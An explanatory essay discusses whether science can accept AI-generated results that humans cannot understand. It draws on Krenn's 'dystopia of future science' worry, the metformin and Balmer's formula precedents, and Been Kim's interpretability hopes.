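In November 2026 *MIT Technology Review* published "AI learns from us. How can we learn from AI?", an excerpt from a book by the journalist and neuroscientist Grace Huckins. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), Krenn warns in the excerpt that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science" and finds it unacceptable because he thinks the goal of physics is to understand everything from first principles.

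However, scientists and doctors have long used things they only partly understood. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors have prescribed for decades although nobody fully understands how it works. Physicists used Balmer's formula for the light from hydrogen for almost 30 years before they could explain it. According to the Living Library's description of Huckins's book, scientists have already used AI predictions to design drug candidates and help paralysed people speak. The description also raises the question of whether scientists should still seek understanding if prediction alone can improve lives.

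An Asimov Press essay argues that metformin is not a reassuring precedent. People developed the drug through a long series of steps, from herbal medicine to clinical trials, whereas AI systems might work with concepts that people do not share. The essay warns that useful discoveries could then go unused because people cannot interpret them well enough to apply them. That would be true of a result so obscure that nobody knew what to make or measure. But if an AI system named a molecule, chemists could make it and doctors could test it in a trial without knowing why it worked.

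These examples show that people can benefit from results they do not understand. Krenn can accept this, because his objection is that physics would lose its purpose, and useful drugs do not answer that. In Stanford's *Is data advancing science at the cost of deeper insight?* (2025), Huckins describes how scientists applying for grants often have to emphasise how their work will solve practical problems. This pressure could make the loss of purpose easy to overlook.

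Krenn thinks new tools, perhaps based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Been Kim, one of the researchers on the AlphaZero study, hopes to teach people at least part of what networks know. According to the article, science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and scientists would probably be unhappy with a method they could not fully explain to their colleagues.

Physicists could still test whether Krenn's approach works by dividing a solution that nobody understands into pieces and asking colleagues to predict how each piece responds to a change. Then they could ask them to predict how the whole solution responds, because someone may understand every piece without understanding how the pieces work together.
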